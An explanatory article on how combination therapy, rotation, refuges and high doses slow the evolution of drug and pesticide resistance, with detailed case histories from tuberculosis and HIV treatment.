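# Combination therapy, refuges and high-dose strategies for slowing the evolution of resistance

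## How resistance evolves and how treatment can slow it

Resistance management is the study and practice of keeping treatments such as drugs and pesticides effective against populations that can evolve. When a treatment kills most of a population of bacteria, viruses, insects, weeds or cancer cells, the few survivors multiply and their descendants inherit whatever let them survive. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) reports that most *Staphylococcus aureus* bacteria sampled in British hospitals were resistant to penicillin just six years after the drug was introduced. *Heterogeneity of selection and the evolution of resistance* (REX Consortium, 2013), by a group of French agricultural scientists, estimates that a new antibiotic takes about ten years and up to a billion dollars to develop. Much effort therefore goes into making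 existing treatments last, by using several at once, alternating them, leaving part of a population untreated, or raising the dose. The argument for each method depends on some simple population arithmetic.

### Variation, selection and growth

A replicator is anything that copies itself and passes on its traits, such as a virus, a cell, an insect or a self-copying computer program. Copying is imperfect, so any large population contains variants. Resistance is an inherited change that lets a replicator multiply under a treatment that stops others of its kind. *Biological lessons for strategic resistance management* (Blumstein, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual mechanisms, which are avoiding the harmful agent, isolating it, destroying it or making it inert. A typical example of resistance is a bacterium that pumps out an antibiotic more effectively.

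Some resistant variants exist before treatment begins (standing variation), and others arise by new mutation during treatment. The review *The evolutionary origins of pesticide resistance* finds that herbicide resistance comes largely from standing variation, fungicide resistance mostly from new mutations, and insecticide resistance from both. For HIV patients on standard combination therapy, *Standing Genetic Variation and the Evolution of Drug Resistance in HIV* estimates about a 6% chance that resistance becomes established from standing variation, and a 3.7% chance per year that it does so from new mutations. At that rate, the cumulative risk from new mutations equals the risk from standing variation after roughly a year and a half.

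Resistant variants usually start out rare because resistance tends to carry a fitness cost, meaning reduced growth where the treatment is absent. Melnyk, Wong and Kassen (2014), in *The fitness costs of antibiotic resistance mutations*, pooled published measurements and found that single resistance mutations were generally costly, although several drug classes and bacterial species showed no cost on average. Further mutations may offset the cost of the first, as *The genomic basis of adaptation to the fitness cost of rifampicin resistance* explains. Selection then does little to restore susceptibility when treatment stops.

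A population's reproduction number, R, is the average number of successful copies that each replicator leaves. The population grows when R is above 1, doubling every generation at R = 2, and shrinks when R is below 1. If R stays there, the population dies out, so a treatment can succeed without stopping all reproduction. For example, a virus with an R of 1.66 among fully susceptible hosts cannot spread once 40% of hosts are immune, because 1.66 × 0.6 is just under 1.

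### The multiplication argument

In a population of N replicators, each copy gains resistance to one treatment with probability u₁ and to a second treatment with probability u₂. One round of copying produces about N·u₁ variants resistant to the first treatment. If the two mutations occur independently, a copy gains both with probability u₁·u₂, and the expected number of doubly resistant variants is N·u₁·u₂.

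For a population of a billion (N = 10⁹) and mutation rates of one in ten million (u₁ = u₂ = 10⁻⁷), this gives 100 cells resistant to each treatment but only 0.00001 resistant to both, or an average of one doubly resistant cell per 100,000 such infections. Physicians first applied this reasoning to treating tuberculosis.

Both figures also rise in proportion to the population size, N. Kennedy and Read use this to explain why resistance to vaccines is rare. A vaccine acts before an infection has grown large. In one rodent experiment, tuberculosis vaccination cut the peak number of bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. In the example, having a million bacteria instead of a billion lowers the expected number of singly resistant cells from 100 to 0.1.

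These figures are on the low side because N·u includes only mutants from the latest round of copying, and mutants from earlier rounds leave descendants. In a population at equilibrium, a variant with fitness cost s settles at a frequency of about u/s, so a 10% fitness cost would mean 1,000 singly resistant cells of each kind and about 0.001 doubly resistant ones. Laboratory stocks show the same excess. In *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, Gandon, Guillemet and colleagues (2024) worked with a virus that infects bacteria and mutates to escape a given bacterial defence about 2.8 times in ten million copyings. Their starting stock contained escape mutants against two such defences at 3.7 and 1.7 per million, which is 13 and 6 times the mutation rate, but they detected no double mutants.

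### Stepwise resistance and the redundancy condition

The multiplication argument is incomplete because it counts only replicators that gain both resistances at once. Suppose that the 100 cells resistant to the first treatment can still grow while both treatments are acting, and that they double every generation. After 17 generations, which take a fast-growing bacterium only hours, there are about 13 million of them. One copy in ten million gains the second resistance, so a doubly resistant cell has probably appeared. In this process, called stepwise resistance, the population gains its resistances one at a time, and selection enlarges the group of single mutants before the second mutation occurs.

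If the second treatment holds those 100 cells at R = 0.5, each leaves on average half a copy in the next generation, a quarter in the one after, and so on, for a total of R/(1 − R) = 1 further copy before the lineage dies out. The 100 cells therefore make about 100 more copies, and the chance that one of these gains the second resistance is 100 × 10⁻⁷, or 0.00001, which is as small as the chance of a simultaneous double mutation. At R = 0.99, each cell leaves on average 99 further copies, and the chance is about a hundred times greater.

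This leads to the redundancy condition, which requires that a variant resistant to one treatment still have R below 1, and preferably well below 1, under the others. Two weak drugs that control an infection only together do not meet this condition, because a cell that resists either of them can grow.

Gandon and colleagues tested the role of single mutants by introducing a virus into small bacterial cultures in which 90% of the bacteria were immune. In some cultures every immune bacterium carried two defences, A and B, while in others half of the immune bacteria carried A and half carried B. They used 96 replicate cultures for each arrangement and starting dose. The virus was least likely to escape even one defence where every immune bacterium carried both. Viruses that had escaped both defences were most common in the divided cultures, even though no bacterium there carried both. A virus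 that had escaped A could grow on the A bacteria, which gave its descendants many chances to escape B. Adding singly defended bacteria to doubly defended ones also made escape easier, for the same reason.

The condition also fails if susceptible replicators keep growing somewhere. Nicholson and Antal (2019), in *Competing evolutionary paths in growing populations with applications to multidrug resistance*, modelled populations in which cells divide, die and mutate at random. They showed that the likelihood of each route to double resistance is proportional to the product of the mutation rates along it, divided by the fitness costs of the intermediate stages. In one simulated case, the single mutants died faster than they divided and would have died out on their own. But 58% of runs still reached the final type through them rather than by a direct jump, because the original population was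 growing freely and kept producing more of them. Holding single mutants below R = 1 is therefore not enough if the treatment leaves a sanctuary, a place that it does not reach or reaches too weakly to stop growth.

### What the argument assumes

The first assumption is that resistance to each treatment requires a separate mutation. In cross-resistance, one inherited change protects against two or more treatments, so the mutation rates no longer multiply. If a single mutation with a rate of 10⁻⁷ defeats both treatments, the expected number of doubly resistant cells in the example rises from 0.00001 back to 100. Blumstein and colleagues cite an insect gene called *kdr*, which protects against both DDT and the pyrethroid insecticides because both act on the same channels in nerve cells. Kennedy and Read describe a bacterial disease of farmed salmon and trout in which four separate lineages each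 overcame a vaccine through a single mutation. The vaccine raised immunity against many targets, but each mutation disabled the system that exported several of them.

The treatments must also act at the same time. Gifford, Berríos-Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Mutators can drive the evolution of multi-resistance to antibiotics*, exposed *E. coli* to two antibiotics whose concentrations doubled daily for six days, so that for the first few days neither drug was strong enough to stop growth. Ordinary populations never became doubly resistant under the combination. Between 23% and 62% of populations that included "mutators", bacteria with faulty DNA repair that mutate 10 to 1,000 times faster than normal, did so, depending on the treatment and the share of mutators. A simulation that allowed bacteria to gain only one resistance at a time reproduced this result, so simultaneous mutations aren't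 needed to explain it, even though a hundredfold rise in both mutation rates makes them 10,000 times as common. Most natural lapses are more abrupt than a six-day ramp, since one drug may leave the body sooner than another or a patient may stop taking it. Where or when only one part of a combination is acting, the treatment is effectively a monotherapy.

Each drug in a combination must also reach all of the tissue. Nicholson and Antal considered a body or tumour in which drug A reaches further than drug B, leaving a zone with only A. Extending A's reach shrinks the sanctuary where neither drug acts, but it also creates a zone where cells resistant to A thrive and can then acquire resistance to B. In their model, extending A speeds up resistance whenever the share of the tissue that lacks at least one drug exceeds the fitness cost divided by the cell migration rate.

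Finally, the replicators must be unable to combine resistances from different lineages. The example population contains 100 cells resistant to each treatment, and if these can exchange genes, a doubly resistant cell can arise without a new mutation. Many bacteria do exchange genes, often on plasmids, small rings of DNA that pass from cell to cell. The model of Gandon and colleagues omits this exchange. In animals that reproduce sexually, however, mixing genes can slow resistance, because a rare doubly resistant individual nearly always mates with a susceptible one, and the shuffling of genes between generations then separates the two resistances. The REX Consortium accordingly lists a high rate of such shuffling among the conditions that favour combinations. All of this also assumes that variation is blind, which is reasonable for microbes and insects but not for attackers who learn.

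### Five strategies

*Combination* means that two or more treatments act on the same individual replicators at the same time. It is the only strategy that uses the multiplication argument directly, because an individual resistant to one treatment is simultaneously exposed to the other. A crop that makes two or more toxins against the same pest is a combination that breeders call a pyramid.

*Rotation* means using treatments one after another across a whole population, switching on a schedule and before resistance is widespread. The second treatment is meant to kill the offspring of those that survived the first. Rotation works better when resistant variants survive or reproduce less well than susceptible ones in the absence of the treatment they resist, because they then become rarer while it is out of use.

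In a *mosaic*, different individuals or areas receive different treatments at the same time. Resistance to one treatment is then useful in only part of the population, which slows its spread. Hospital researchers call this "mixing", but insecticide researchers use that word for combinations.

A *refuge* is an area left untreated so that susceptible individuals survive and breed. These susceptible individuals compete with resistant ones and, in species that reproduce sexually, mate with them, which can dilute resistance in the next generation.

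The *high-dose* strategy uses enough of a treatment to kill partly resistant variants along with susceptible ones. In medicine, the strategy goes back to Paul Ehrlich, a pioneer of drug treatment, who urged doctors to treat aggressively.

In models, combination usually does better than other ways of using several treatments. The REX Consortium collected 29 modelling papers and found that combination outlasted rotation in 14 of 16 comparisons and mosaics in 5 of 7. Rotation and mosaics performed about equally, and both did better than using one treatment until it fails and then switching. In the 8 empirical comparisons with rotation, however, combination did better in only 2 and tied in 5. Some of its advantage in the models arises because a full-dose combination uses twice as much pesticide or drug.

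In *Beyond redundant kill* (2022), Madgwick and Kanitz, both employees of the pesticide company Syngenta, use a simple model to show how much depends on the strength of each component. It starts with one resistant insect in a billion and counts the generations until half are resistant. The table gives the results of their formulas for using two insecticides in combination and for using the same two one after the other.

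| Share of insects exposed | Share of exposed susceptible insects killed by each insecticide | Generations, one after the other | Generations, combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 29 | 120 |
| 80% | 50% | 81 | 51 |
| 100% | 95% | 14 | 7 |

With strong insecticides and a fifth of the insects unexposed, the combination lasts four times as long. With weak ones it fails sooner, because insects resistant to one insecticide often survive the other, so the redundancy condition is not met. The last row is compatible with the demand for complete coverage because the model tracks only the proportions of resistant and susceptible insects, not their total number. A treatment that reaches the whole population and kills 99.75% of susceptible individuals may well wipe out an infection, in which case the proportions do not matter. Farmers rarely expect to wipe out a pest across a region, so they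 benefit from a supply of untreated, susceptible insects. The untreated area should be free of both insecticides, because treating it with only one favours the single mutants.

### Dose and the mutant selection window

If the dose is high enough, a replicator can also need two mutations at once to survive a single drug. The review *Quinolones* describes experiments from the late 1990s that showed this. Researchers grew mycobacteria, the group that includes the tuberculosis bacterium, on plates containing increasing concentrations of a fluoroquinolone antibiotic and counted the colonies. Low concentrations did not affect the count. It fell sharply at the concentration that stops susceptible cells, then levelled off over a broad range because various single mutants could still grow. At a much higher concentration it fell sharply again, because the drug stopped even the most resistant single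 mutants. Above that concentration, a cell needs two or more mutations together to grow.

The doses between the two falls form the mutant selection window, which favours resistant variants over susceptible ones. Below it, resistant cells have little or no advantage, although *Mutant Prevention Concentration, Frequency of Spontaneous Mutant Selection, and Mutant Selection Window* reports that mutants can arise there too. The same paper puts the upper limit at between 4 and more than 32 times the lower one, depending on the drug and the strain. Many patients could not tolerate such an increase in dose. Combining drugs is another way to avoid the window, because a cell that can grow at a given concentration of one drug still has to survive the other.

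Raising the dose may do harm when no tolerable dose can suppress a resistant mutant. Day and Read (2016) analysed this case in *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* They write the probability that resistance emerges as 1 − e^(−H), where the hazard H is the sum of one part from mutants that arise during treatment and another from mutants already present when it starts. A higher dose kills susceptible cells faster, so fewer new mutants arise, but it also removes the competitors that had kept existing mutants rare, an effect known as competitive release. In their models, these opposing effects make the hazard greatest at an intermediate dose. The best choice is then either the highest dose the patient can tolerate or the lowest that still works, and small changes in the assumed growth and mutation rates can change which is better.

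## Tuberculosis: the first combination therapy and what erodes it

Tuberculosis is a bacterial infection, usually of the lungs. The multiplication argument applies unusually well to its cause, *Mycobacterium tuberculosis*. Castro, Borrell and Gagneux (2020) explain in *The within-host evolution of antimicrobial resistance in Mycobacterium tuberculosis* that the bacterium has no resistance plasmids and rarely exchanges genes, so its resistance comes almost entirely from mutations in its own chromosome. Doctors nevertheless began with a single drug, and their trials showed how quickly resistance could appear within a patient.

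### Streptomycin alone

Streptomycin, which Albert Schatz discovered in 1944, was the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis. Britain could afford only a little of it after the war, so the Medical Research Council (MRC) used its supply for a randomised trial. Crofton (2004), who worked on the trial, describes its design in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy*. The patients were 15 to 30 years old and had severe, recent disease in both lungs. Numbered envelopes in random order assigned 55 of them to streptomycin with bed rest and 52 to bed rest alone, the standard treatment. Three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays without knowing who had received the drug.

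After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died, against 15 of the others. But 47 of the 55 still had live bacilli in their sputum, and over the next six months deaths were similar in the two groups, with 8 more among the streptomycin patients and 9 among the rest. Patients who had improved got worse again as their bacilli became resistant. The MRC had planned six months of daily injections but stopped them after four.

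Bignall, Clegg and colleagues (1950) report in *Intermittent Dosage in the Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin* that 35 of 41 cases in the trial yielded bacilli more than ten times as resistant as an ordinary laboratory strain, generally within two months. The bacteriologist Marjorie Pyle had tracked the rise of resistance in sputum samples. In one of her patients, resistant bacilli rose from 1 in 88,750 before treatment to 1 in 367 after five weeks, according to *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017).

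Bignall and colleagues first tried to solve the problem without a second drug. They reasoned that if resistant bacilli grow less well without streptomycin, breaks in treatment might let them die out. They assigned 45 patients to streptomycin in alternate weeks, in alternate months, or continuously on one of two schedules, with the same total dose over six months. Resistance appeared at about the same time in every group, which did not support the idea, though with only 9 to 13 patients per group the trial could have missed a delay of much less than a month. A few weeks without the drug is probably too short for a modest growth disadvantage to reverse an enrichment as large as the one Pyle measured.

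### Adding a second drug

The other drug available was para-aminosalicylic acid (PAS), a synthetic compound that the chemist Jörgen Lehmann had chosen from more than 50 related ones. The MRC's next trial, published in 1950, kept the design of the first and compared streptomycin plus PAS with each drug alone. After 120 days, 70% of patients on streptomycin alone had streptomycin-resistant bacilli, compared with at most 9% of those on the combination.

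A follow-up trial varied the dose of PAS. Kerantzas and Jacobs report that 5 grams a day was enough for patients to improve, but 41% of them had streptomycin-resistant bacilli after five months, compared with 7% of those on 20 grams a day.

The redundancy condition explains the difference. A severe case involves between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ bacilli, so at Pyle's starting frequency a patient would have roughly 1,000 to 100,000 streptomycin-resistant bacilli before treatment. Streptomycin does not affect these, so PAS alone has to hold them below R = 1. The lower dose evidently failed to do so in many patients. Doctors could not have seen this from the patients' early progress, because streptomycin was still killing the susceptible majority.

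### Isoniazid and the three-drug estimate

Isoniazid, a more powerful drug, came into use in 1952. As with streptomycin, resistance developed when doctors gave it alone, and isoniazid resistance was present in 70% of cases after three months. Doctors considered the combination of isoniazid, streptomycin and PAS the first curative regimen. Relapse rates were as low as 4% among patients who took the three drugs for one to two years.

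Kerantzas and Jacobs attribute much of this success to the multiplication argument. If about 1 bacillus in 10⁵ resists streptomycin, and the frequencies for the other two drugs are similar and independent, then the share that resists all three is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁵.

A patient with a severe case and 10¹⁰ bacilli would then have an expected 0.00001 triply resistant bacilli, so only about one such patient in 100,000 would carry any before treatment. Among patients with 10⁸ bacilli, one in ten million would.

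The third drug also protected patients who had caught a strain that was already resistant. At the time, between 1% and 3% of new patients had bacilli resistant to any given one of the three drugs. If the figure was 3% for each drug and the resistances were independent, about 6% of patients on two drugs would have had only one effective drug, compared with about 0.3% of those on three.

Later drugs made treatment shorter and easier. The most important was rifampicin, which entered use in the late 1960s. The standard course now lasts six months, partly because dormant bacilli are hard to kill. Patients take isoniazid, rifampicin, pyrazinamide and ethambutol for two months, then only isoniazid and rifampicin for four more. Doctors call tuberculosis multidrug-resistant when it resists both isoniazid and rifampicin.

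### Double resistance before treatment

The traditional calculation multiplies the mutation rates per cell division for isoniazid and rifampicin resistance, giving about 1 in 10¹⁶. Earlier researchers concluded that only one patient in ten million would have doubly resistant bacilli before treatment, and that multidrug resistance must therefore result from bad treatment. Colijn, Cohen and colleagues (2011), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy*, modelled an infection growing from a single susceptible bacillus and estimated that between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 patients would have such bacilli before treatment.

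Their estimate is higher because it includes stepwise resistance, which can occur even without drug exposure. A bacillus that becomes resistant to isoniazid early in the infection leaves many descendants, and any of them can later gain resistance to rifampicin. The timing of the first mutation is random, so some patients carry many times the model's average of about 5,000 isoniazid-resistant bacilli.

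The immune system constantly kills some bacilli, so an infection has gone through far more divisions than its final size suggests. This adds to the risk because each division is another chance to mutate. Suppose it took 30,000 divisions to produce the 5,000 isoniazid-resistant bacilli alive at diagnosis. Resistance to rifampicin arises about 3.3 times in a billion divisions, so the chance that one of those divisions produced a doubly resistant bacillus is 30,000 × 3.3 × 10⁻⁹, or about 1 in 10,000. The model's estimates range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 3,000, and the chance that such a bacillus still has living descendants at diagnosis is about a tenth of that.

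Double resistance can also arise during treatment, while the drugs are clearing the singly resistant bacilli. In the model, this is more likely with a drug that kills bacilli than with one that stops them dividing, if both shrink the population equally fast, because bacilli exposed to the killing drug keep dividing and mutating as their numbers fall. Colijn and colleagues estimate that double resistance could emerge before or during treatment in as many as 1 in 2,500 patients who receive fully effective treatment.

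That is still too rare to explain most of the world's resistance. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that 10.6 million people developed tuberculosis in 2025 and that 370,000 developed a rifampicin-resistant form (Smith, 2026, *WHO report*). At 1 in 2,500, treating all 10.6 million would produce about 4,000 doubly resistant cases. Faulty treatment and person-to-person spread of resistant strains must account for nearly all the rest.

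### How practice undoes the combination

In 1952 Crofton moved to Edinburgh, where his team traced failures of drug treatment to resistance that followed poor prescribing or patients not taking their drugs. They reached cure rates of 100% for tuberculosis of the lungs by correcting both problems and testing each patient's bacilli for resistance. For some years, doctors elsewhere did not believe the figures. Worldwide, treatment now succeeds in about 90% of patients whose disease is susceptible to the standard drugs.

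Much of the trouble comes from hidden monotherapy, in which only one drug in a supposed combination is acting. Kitcat (1954), in *Practical Points in the Home Treatment of Tuberculosis*, complained that chest physicians often met patients to whom other doctors had given long courses of streptomycin alone. Patients can also treat themselves with a single drug where pharmacies sell tuberculosis drugs without supervision. A patient may stop taking the one pill that causes nausea, or a clinic may run out of one drug and hand out the others. Colijn and colleagues also list poor-quality and counterfeit pills, and drugs that the gut fails to absorb, as causes. Missing every drug at once is less obviously dangerous, but drugs leave the body at different speeds, so one can be left acting alone. Researchers have modelled this problem in more detail for HIV.

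Doctors can also create hidden monotherapy by adding a single new drug to a failing regimen. The surviving bacilli often resist every drug already in the regimen, so the new drug acts alone. If the patient improves briefly and relapses, and the doctor adds another drug, the bacilli become resistant to one drug at a time. Mahmoudi and Iseman (1993), in *Pitfalls in the Care of Patients with Tuberculosis*, reviewed the records of 35 patients with multidrug-resistant disease at a specialist hospital in Denver. They found treatment errors in 28 cases, and adding one drug to a failing regimen was among the most common. It is safer to add at least two drugs that the patient's bacilli have not been exposed to.

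Undiagnosed resistance has the same effect even when everyone follows the standard regimen. A patient whose bacilli already resist isoniazid starts with three working drugs. After two months, the patient stops taking pyrazinamide and ethambutol, which leaves rifampicin as the only working drug for the remaining four months.

### Supervised treatment and combined pills

The main response to missed doses has been directly observed therapy, in which a health worker or volunteer watches the patient swallow each dose. *The Effect of Directly Observed Therapy on the Rates of Drug Resistance and Relapse in Tuberculosis* (Weis, Slocum and colleagues, 1994) compared the years before and after a Texas county made it standard. Resistance acquired during treatment fell from 14% to 2.1%, and relapses fell from 20.9% to 5.5%. However, other parts of the county's care may have improved over the same period.

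Randomised trials have been less encouraging. *Directly observed therapy for treating tuberculosis* (Karumbi and Garner, 2015) pooled trials that compared supervised treatment with letting patients take their drugs unsupervised. Cure rates without supervision were only 41% to 67%, and supervision raised them by a factor of just 1.08, which could be due to chance. A patient who cannot afford the journey to a clinic, or the loss of a day's pay, may miss supervised doses as well as unsupervised ones. In national surveys reported to WHO, the disease cost an average of 47% of affected households more than a fifth of their annual income.

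Pills that contain several drugs in a fixed ratio should help in a different way, because a patient can't take one drug without the others. *Fixed-dose combinations of drugs versus single-drug formulations for treating pulmonary tuberculosis* (Gallardo et al., 2016) pooled 13 trials and found little or no difference in treatment failure or deaths. Relapse was, if anything, slightly more common with the combined pills.

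These results do not rule out a benefit against resistance. Few patients in a well-run trial acquire resistance during treatment, and the patients in these trials mostly had a reliable supply of all their drugs. Combined pills should help most where one drug can run out before the others or where patients buy their drugs one by one. But neither measure helps a patient who started with resistant bacilli, or whose drugs do not reach the infection.

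### Drug levels inside the lung

Tuberculosis causes lumps of inflamed tissue in the lung, many of which have a core of dead, cheese-like material called caseum. Some lumps break open into cavities that hold very large numbers of bacilli. Blood vessels do not reach the caseum, so drugs must seep in from the edge. Three groups have measured how far the drugs get, using tissue that surgeons removed from patients.

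Prideaux, Via and colleagues (2015), in *The association between sterilizing activity and drug distribution into tuberculosis lesions*, mapped the drugs across thin slices of tissue. Rifampicin built up in caseum over repeated doses, and pyrazinamide also penetrated it well, but moxifloxacin, a fluoroquinolone antibiotic, spread into it poorly. The researchers proposed that such differences create places and times in which only one drug is acting, so bacilli could gain resistance to one drug at a time. On this view, the remedy is to combine drugs that reach the same places.

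Dheda, Lenders and colleagues (2018) put more weight on low drug concentrations in *Drug-Penetration Gradients Associated with Acquired Drug Resistance in Patients with Tuberculosis*. They studied 14 patients whom drugs had failed to cure, measuring drug levels at seven sites in each cavity and growing bacilli from the same sites. Levels of every drug fell steeply with distance into the cavity. Bacilli tended to be more resistant to a drug where its level was lower, and all the sites had concentrations known to favour resistant variants.

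Strydom, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Tuberculosis drugs' distribution and emergence of resistance in patient's lung lesions*, reached a similar conclusion from 15 patients and a model of how seven drugs move from blood into tissue. In patients who absorb less rifampicin and isoniazid than most, standard doses would leave these drugs below effective levels in caseum and cavities for over 12 hours a day. Contrary to the earlier maps, they found moxifloxacin more concentrated in diseased tissue than in blood. If low drug levels are the main problem, the remedy is to raise the dose.

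This evidence doesn't settle which mechanism matters more. Surgeons operate on few tuberculosis patients, and those patients have unusually severe or stubborn disease. Resistance would also correlate with low drug levels under either mechanism, because a drug acts alone wherever its partner barely reaches. A trial that raised doses and measured new resistance would distinguish the two.

Trials of higher doses mainly measure cure rather than resistance. Treatment Action Group's *Research Round Up*, a summary of a conference in November 2026, describes two trials that tested whether high doses of rifampicin could shorten treatment. In one, 35 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, more than three times the usual dose, cut the course from six months to four with equally good results. In the other, the shorter regimens were less effective and less safe than standard treatment.

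### Bedaquiline and the six-month regimens

Patients with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis used to need 9 to 20 months of treatment, often with severe side effects. In 2022 WHO recommended BPaLM, a six-month course of bedaquiline, pretomanid, linezolid and moxifloxacin. *A 24-Week, All-Oral Regimen for Rifampin-Resistant Tuberculosis* (Nyang'wa, Berry and colleagues, 2022) had compared it with the longer treatments. Death, treatment failure, abandoned treatment or relapse occurred in 11% of the BPaLM group and 48% of the comparison group, a difference largely due to fewer BPaLM patients having to stop treatment early. A South African trial with more than 400 participants has since confirmed that another six-month regimen is effective, according to Wits University's *South Africa’s tuberculosis research changes global medical practice* (2026) and GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026).

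The short regimens accounted for 42% of treatments for rifampicin-resistant disease in 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Resistance is emerging as their use grows, and Gesund.at's *Schweizer Studie zeigt Resistenzen gegen Tuberkulose-Therapie* (2025) describes Swiss research that found resistance to the regimen in 27 countries.

The best recent figures on bedaquiline come from South Africa's Western Cape. IDSA Reporter's *Primary bedaquiline resistance raises TB concerns* (2026) summarises a review of 1,648 patients there with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis whose bacilli had been tested in laboratories. Of these, 219 (13%) had bedaquiline resistance. In 146 of them it was present before treatment or within the first month, and 81 of this group had no record of ever taking the drug. Many had probably caught a resistant strain, although the researchers did no genetic tests to confirm this.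 Corner and Mason had warned of such spread in *Streptomycin* (1951), calling resistant strains "a potential menace to the rest of the community".

Cross-resistance is another possible explanation. Mutations in the gene *Rv0678* make the bacillus pump out both bedaquiline and clofazimine, an old leprosy drug that doctors also use against resistant tuberculosis. Clofazimine treatment can therefore select for bedaquiline resistance in someone who has never taken bedaquiline, and the researchers did not know which patients had taken it. Among the bedaquiline-resistant patients with test results, 59% also had clofazimine resistance.

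Many patients who start BPaLM also have fewer than four working drugs. *Predicting resistance to fluoroquinolones among patients with rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis* found fluoroquinolone resistance in 34.2% of 5,175 patients in eight countries of eastern Europe, the Caucasus and central Asia. Moxifloxacin is likely to add little for these patients, so bedaquiline, pretomanid and linezolid have to protect one another from resistance. In the Western Cape, 39% of the tested patients with bedaquiline resistance also had fluoroquinolone resistance, which would leave them with pretomanid and linezolid. Linezolid resistance was very rare there, but some patients have to reduce or stop linezolid because of its toxicity. Of the 80 bedaquiline-resistant patients whose outcome was known, 28 died and 27 completed treatment or were cured.

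Faster testing would prevent some of this. South Africa began testing all patients with rifampicin-resistant disease for bedaquiline resistance in 2023, but results took about two months, a third of the treatment course. Genetic sequencing, available there since January 2026, has cut the wait to 16–22 days. Most countries with many cases have less capacity. Worldwide, only 42% of the people who developed rifampicin-resistant tuberculosis in 2025 started treatment for it, leaving more than 200,000 who could pass on their strains. Total funding was $6.6 billion, 30% of the annual target for 2027, according to *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule* (Shetty, 2026).

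Doctors may soon use bedaquiline far more widely. Treatment Action Group describes two trials in which four-month regimens containing it shortened the treatment of drug-susceptible tuberculosis, one of them with results as good as the standard six months. A shorter course gives patients less time to miss doses and clinics less time to run out of drugs. But countries reported 8.4 million newly diagnosed patients in 2025, compared with about 155,000 who started treatment for rifampicin-resistant disease. Giving bedaquiline to even a tenth of the newly diagnosed patients would multiply the number of people taking it several times over. That would also multiply the chances for resistance to a drug that patients with resistant disease now depend on.

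## HIV: why three drugs work, and where only one is acting

HIV evolves much faster than the tuberculosis bacterium. It infects immune cells, where an enzyme called reverse transcriptase copies its RNA genome into DNA. A second enzyme, integrase, inserts that DNA into the cell's own, and a third, protease, cuts the proteins of new virus particles into working form. Most HIV drugs block one of these enzymes. Two classes block reverse transcriptase. Nucleosides, such as zidovudine and lamivudine, are defective building blocks of DNA, while non-nucleosides, such as efavirenz and nevirapine, bind elsewhere on the enzyme. A resistance mutation rarely protects the virus against more than one class, so combining drugs from several classes largely avoids cross-resistance.

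### From one drug to three

When doctors prescribed the first HIV drugs alone, resistance appeared in nearly every patient within six months and sometimes within weeks (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021, *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance*). In one patient on zidovudine, a marker of the virus became undetectable, then rose again from week 16 while the patient was still taking the drug. Zidovudine evidently kept R below 1 for susceptible virus but not for a resistant variant.

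Doctors began using three drugs together in 1995. In a trial of 97 patients published in 1997, one group took zidovudine, lamivudine and the protease inhibitor indinavir. After 24 weeks, the virus had fallen below 500 copies per millilitre of blood in 28 of 31 patients in this group, compared with 12 of 28 on indinavir alone and none of 30 on zidovudine and lamivudine. A larger trial, ACTG 320, enrolled 1,156 patients with advanced disease and ended early because the three-drug group was doing much better. In that group, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of patients on two nucleosides.

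Patients in both trials had taken zidovudine before, so many probably carried virus resistant to it. For them, zidovudine plus lamivudine meant adding one new drug to a failing treatment, a practice tuberculosis doctors had learned to avoid. Patients in the three-drug groups started two new drugs together.

### The arithmetic for HIV

Feder and colleagues added up the rates of all the single mutations known to cause resistance to each drug. The totals range from about 4 in 100,000 replications for tenofovir, a widely used reverse transcriptase inhibitor, to 20 in 100,000 for the protease inhibitor lopinavir. A typical rate of 10 in 100,000 is about 30,000 times the rate at which tuberculosis bacilli become resistant to rifampicin.

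Their simulations start with roughly 150,000 infected cells, each living for about a day. This is an "effective" population size, which researchers infer from the virus's genetic diversity. The real number of infected cells is larger, so the table also shows a population 100 times as big. The table gives the expected number of new variants per day in an untreated patient, assuming that resistance to each drug needs one mutation and that the mutations are independent.

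| Variant resistant to | 150,000 infected cells | 15 million infected cells |
|---|---|---|
| One given drug | 15 a day | 1,500 a day |
| Two given drugs | One every 2 years | One a week |
| Three given drugs | One every 18,000 years | One every 180 years |

On these figures, one drug cannot prevent resistance, and two may or may not be enough. Three should be enough, provided that variants resistant to one or two of the drugs cannot multiply in the meantime.

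HIV treatment appears to meet this redundancy condition easily. In the simulations, an infected cell gives rise to 10 others without drugs. A drug that blocks 99% of new infections would reduce R from 10 to 0.1, and a second, equally strong drug acting independently would reduce it to 0.001. A virus that resists one of three such drugs is still exposed to the other two, so it should leave almost no descendants.

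### Resistance on three drugs

Patients on three drugs still developed resistance. Feder and colleagues examined resistance data that Kempf and colleagues published in 2004, from a trial in which 327 patients took two nucleosides, lamivudine and stavudine, and the protease inhibitor nelfinavir. Within two years, 79 patients (24%) had resistant virus. About half of these cases appeared in the second year, so resistant variants present before treatment cannot have caused them all.

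Of the 79 patients, 35 had virus that resisted one drug, 36 had virus that resisted two, and only 8 had virus that resisted all three. The one drug was lamivudine in all 35 cases, and the two drugs were lamivudine and nelfinavir in 35 of the 36. The virus therefore seems to have become resistant to lamivudine first, then nelfinavir, then stavudine, although the trial did not follow each step within individual patients.

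The order in which resistance appears depends on the drugs in the combination. In a South African study of patients whose treatment with efavirenz, lamivudine and zidovudine had failed, 19 of the 21 viruses resistant to one drug were resistant to efavirenz. All 20 viruses resistant to two drugs were resistant to efavirenz and lamivudine. Lamivudine resistance came second here, though it comes first when lamivudine is combined with a protease inhibitor.

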